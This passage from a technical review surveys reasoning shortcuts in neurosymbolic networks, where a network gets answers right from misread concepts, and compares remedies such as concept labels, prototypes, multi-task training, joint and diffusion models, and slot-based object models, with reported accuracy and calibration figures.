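Takemura and colleagues' definition of symmetry applies the same relabelling to every position. This works for digits, but in many tasks one position holds a colour and another a shape, so the same relabelling can't apply to both. Xu shows that adding dummy values to make the lists of values equally long gives misleading results. With dummy values, symmetry appeared to leave 90.9 per cent of pairs of solutions unexplained in one task with rendered objects, but the figure fell to zero when each position had its own relabelling.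 The criticism doesn't affect the counts in the table, which came from a direct search.

Xu then trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits, ten times for each task, and looked for correct answers that came from wrong digits. Xu found 94 among 40,000 results, all on problems where the product of two digits was 0. One digit then has to be 0, but the other can be anything. No such errors occurred for the 48 other answers where symmetry explained all the alternatives, or for 12 answers that remained ambiguous under a stricter kind of symmetry. So an ambiguity in the rule doesn't always lead to a shortcut in the trained network.

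These errors are milder than exchanging every 0 and 1. A network might read most 3s correctly but mistake a 3 beside a 0 for an 8. To estimate how many such cases ordinary misreadings would cause, Xu simulated independent errors at each network's own error rates. The simulated cases also occurred where the product was 0, but they numbered 6.2 per trained network, compared with 9.4 in the real results. The rule explains where the errors occur, while training seems to make them more common. One possible reason is that when one digit is a known 0, training does not penalize the network for misreading the other.

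Changing the rule so that 7 took over the role of 0 moved all the errors to 7. Giving each position its own reader made little difference. It produced 101 errors, again all where the product was 0. Training on a synthetic version of the rendered-object task produced 20,223 correct answers from wrong concepts, all explained by symmetry. The theory guarantees this for the task, so the result is a useful check on the calculations but not independent evidence.

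### A few labels

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. Suppose 0 and 3 appear only together, as do 1 and 2, and both pairs have a sum of 3. Eight one-to-one readings fit. Telling the network which digit is 0 leaves two, and identifying 1 as well leaves only the correct reading. Takemura and colleagues proved that distinguishing k + 1 readings takes at least

log_r(k + 1)

labels, rounded up, where r is the number of possible concepts. In this example that is log₄ 8, or 1.5, so two labels are the fewest possible.

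These calculations assume that the network already groups images of the same digit perfectly, so that one label applies to the whole group. For MNIST-EvenOdd, two labels are then enough to remove all 35 shortcuts. But in Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the procedure had to label every concept.

The same procedure failed to remove the shortcuts in two other tasks within 100 rounds. This is hard to explain, because each round should label a new concept, and the tasks have only 8 and 21 concepts. Labelling every concept would, by definition, leave only the intended reading, so something other than the procedure as described must have caused the failure.

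Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, gave their network one labelled image of each concept, along with altered copies of it. The average of these examples' internal vectors is the concept's *prototype*. If f(x) is the vector for a new image and z_d is the prototype for digit d, then

P(d | x) ∝ exp(−|f(x) − z_d|²)

Soft-PNet treats an image as more likely to show a digit if the image's vector is close to that digit's prototype. If the digits in a pair of images sum to 10, the possible readings include (4,6), (2,8) and (3,7). Soft-PNet gives more weight to readings whose prototypes are closer to the images' vectors, and trains the network towards those readings.

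The researchers compared Soft-PNet with an earlier prototype method and with one that searches for valid readings without prototypes. They trained on MNIST-EvenOdd and tested on pairs that never appeared in training, each with one even and one odd digit. In Visual Sudoku, the network has to decide whether a four-by-four board of handwritten digits is valid. Renaming the four digits never changes the answer, so 24 one-to-one readings fit every board. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

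| method | EvenOdd, digits | EvenOdd, sums | Sudoku, digits | Sudoku, boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no prototypes | 27.3 | 5.1 | 31.8 | 75.8 |
| earlier prototype method | 85.4 | 73.8 | 98.8 | 91.2 |
| Soft-PNet | 96.4 | 93.0 | 98.6 | 89.8 |

Just one labelled image per digit made a large difference on both tasks. On EvenOdd, the earlier prototype method's digit accuracy also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points compared with 6 for Soft-PNet. The researchers attribute this to some runs learning shortcuts.

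The results without prototypes are harder to interpret. The paper calls these failures reasoning shortcuts too, but its main results for EvenOdd don't include accuracy on familiar pairs. Some runs may just have failed to learn the task.

On Sudoku, Soft-PNet's digit accuracy fell further when it considered only one possible reading at a time than when its prototypes were removed, although the researchers say that removing the prototypes does the most damage. Accuracy fell from 98.6 to 73.0 per cent with one reading at a time and the prototypes kept, and to 90.0 per cent without the prototypes. The method therefore depends on comparing several readings as well as on the labelled images.

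### Training on several tasks

Adding a second task that uses the same reader can rule out a shortcut without labels for individual digits. In exclusive-or, the network can swap 0 and 1 and still answer correctly. If it also has to decide whether both digits are 1, swapping them gives the wrong answer for two 0s and for two 1s.

But the second task has to distinguish between the readings that the first one allows. Multiplication wouldn't help with the original digit pairs, because swapping 0 and 1 leaves their product at 0, and swapping 2 and 3 leaves theirs at 6. Subtraction would help, since 0 − 1 and 1 − 0 have different answers.

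Marconato and colleagues list training on several tasks among the known remedies, along with editing the rule and training the network to reconstruct its input. They name four factors that determine whether shortcuts can occur: the rule, the coverage of the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the loss. A remedy has to change at least one of them. They conclude that finding effective remedies without much labelling is still an open problem.

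### Can a network keep several readings open?

If the data can't settle the reading, a network could at least express uncertainty instead of confidently choosing one. A shared reader makes this difficult because its probabilities for the two images are independent:

P(c₁, c₂ | x) = P(c₁ | x₁) × P(c₂ | x₂)

This *independence assumption* means that, for a given pair of images, uncertainty about one digit is unrelated to uncertainty about the other. It doesn't concern how often the digits occur together in the data.

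In exclusive-or, let p and q be the probabilities that the reader assigns to the first and second image showing a 1. The probability that the digits differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

When two digits differ, the network should give a probability of 1 to their being different. If it reads each digit independently, it can do this only by giving one digit a probability of 1 of being a 1 and the other a probability of 0. If the reader were completely unsure and set both probabilities to ½, the network would answer correctly only half the time. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) fit the data equally well, but an independent reader can't give each pair a probability of ½ without also giving some probability to (0,0) and (1,1).

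Van Krieken and colleagues proved that this problem is widespread. An independent network can represent uncertainty between readings only if the uncertain concepts can take any combination of values without changing the answer. This happens, for example, when a rule ignores a concept, but such rules are of little practical use.

Håkan Karlsson Faronius and Pedro Zuidberg Dos Martires argued in 2025 that independence causes no difficulty in typical neurosymbolic tasks. In their example, a network must decide whether at least one of two binary digits is 0. A network that predicted each digit independently learned the digits, but a more flexible network that chose among all four pairs didn't. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task has no reasoning shortcuts. The answer is "no" only when both digits are 1, so the network can first learn to recognise a 1 and then use mixed pairs to learn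 to recognise a 0.

They compared three kinds of network on both tasks. The *joint* network chooses among all four pairs at once, and the *sequential* one reads the second digit after choosing the first. They also tried a loss that trains the network to spread probability evenly over the readings that fit the label. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

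| network and loss | digits correct, task without shortcuts | calibration error, task without shortcuts | calibration error, exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent, ordinary loss | 99.9% | 0.2 | 55.0 |
| joint, ordinary loss | 69.3% | 29.7 | 45.0 |
| joint, even loss | 75.7% | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| sequential, ordinary loss | 99.9% | 0.1 | 55.0 |
| sequential, even loss | 88.8% | 15.0 | 10.2 |

Both sides are partly right, because independence prevents a network from expressing the uncertainty in exclusive-or, but greater flexibility can make the network worse at recognising the digits. The paper presents the sequential network as succeeding on both tasks, but the network used a different loss for each. No combination of network and loss in the table did best at everything.

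Training several independent networks and averaging their outputs can keep the advantages of separate reading. If half of the networks read the digits correctly and half swap 0 and 1, the average gives (0,1) and (1,0) a probability of ½ each, and every network still answers correctly. The BEARS method uses this approach.

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* uses a network that starts with all the concepts hidden and reveals them in steps, with each step depending on the concepts already revealed. In exclusive-or, it could choose either reading for the first digit and then a consistent reading for the second. The table compares it with DeepProbLog, which predicts each concept independently, and with the version of BEARS based on DeepProbLog. The first three columns of figures show accuracy in per cent.

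| task and method | answers, familiar pairs | concepts, familiar pairs | answers, new pairs | calibration error, familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half, DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 42.8 | 5.8 | 69.4 |
| Half, BEARS | 99.2 | 43.3 | 6.3 | 36.8 |
| Half, diffusion | 99.1 | 71.2 | 28.3 | 4.6 |
| EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 70.8 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 81.0 |
| EvenOdd, BEARS | 92.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 28.8 |
| EvenOdd, diffusion | 98.3 | 20.3 | 0.02 | 2.6 |

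The diffusion model gave much better estimates of when its reading might be wrong. It also recognised more concepts, but on EvenOdd it still got almost every new sum wrong. On BDD-OIA, it was slightly worse than BEARS at recognising the concepts and estimating its confidence. Uncertainty estimates don't supply the missing information, but they can help researchers decide which concepts to label.

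### Finding the parts in a picture

The digit tasks supply each part as a separate image, but a photograph doesn't come divided into objects. *Object-centric* models try to divide the image themselves. Many use *slot attention*, in which a fixed number of vectors, called slots, compete to represent different regions of the image. The slots share weights, so any of them can represent any object.

*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) describes a network that learns to reconstruct each scene from its slots. It uses ten slots for CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. The network divides each slot's vector into sections for properties such as shape and colour, and learns what the sections mean from a small number of labelled images. A separate program then searches the network's descriptions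 for logical rules.

The network learns concepts from labels instead of from the answers to a rule, so the rule's ambiguities can't lead it to a reasoning shortcut. But somebody has to provide the labels. The table shows the network's accuracy, in per cent, for different shares of the 70,000 images.

| images with labels | size | shape | colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88.1 | 71.4 | 21.8 |
| 25% | 97.5 | 84.1 | 82.1 |
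| 75% | 98.0 | 89.4 | 89.2 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 93.1 | 91.4 |

With 700 labelled images, the network learned size quite well but was still poor at colour. The program could still find the simple rule that a scene contains a yellow sphere. It found a rule requiring a large blue sphere and a small yellow one only when the network had labels for at least a quarter of the images. It could not find a rule about a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube with 25 per cent of the images labelled, but it did with 75 per cent.

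Small errors matter more when a rule combines several concepts. If errors in size, shape and colour were independent, a network trained with 25 per cent of the labels would predict all three correctly about 67 per cent of the time for one object and 45 per cent of the time for two. With 1 per cent of the labels, the figure for two objects would be only about 2 per cent.

The best number of slots also depends on how many images are labelled, at least for pictures with only one object of interest. Tiwari and colleagues tested this by using the network to predict diagnoses from photographs of skin lesions. With labels for 1 per cent of the images, two slots gave 67.7 per cent accuracy and a single slot for the whole image gave 49.5 per cent. With labels for 75 per cent, the single slot did better, at 90.0 per cent against 76.5.

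The learned concepts didn't transfer reliably to images that looked different. A network trained on ordinary CLEVR scenes needed further training to handle a version with textured surfaces. After that training, its accuracy was 91 per cent on shape and 98.5 per cent on size, but only 22 per cent on colour. Separating the objects also doesn't separate each object's properties, so the network can still use colour to predict shape if the two are correlated in the labelled images.
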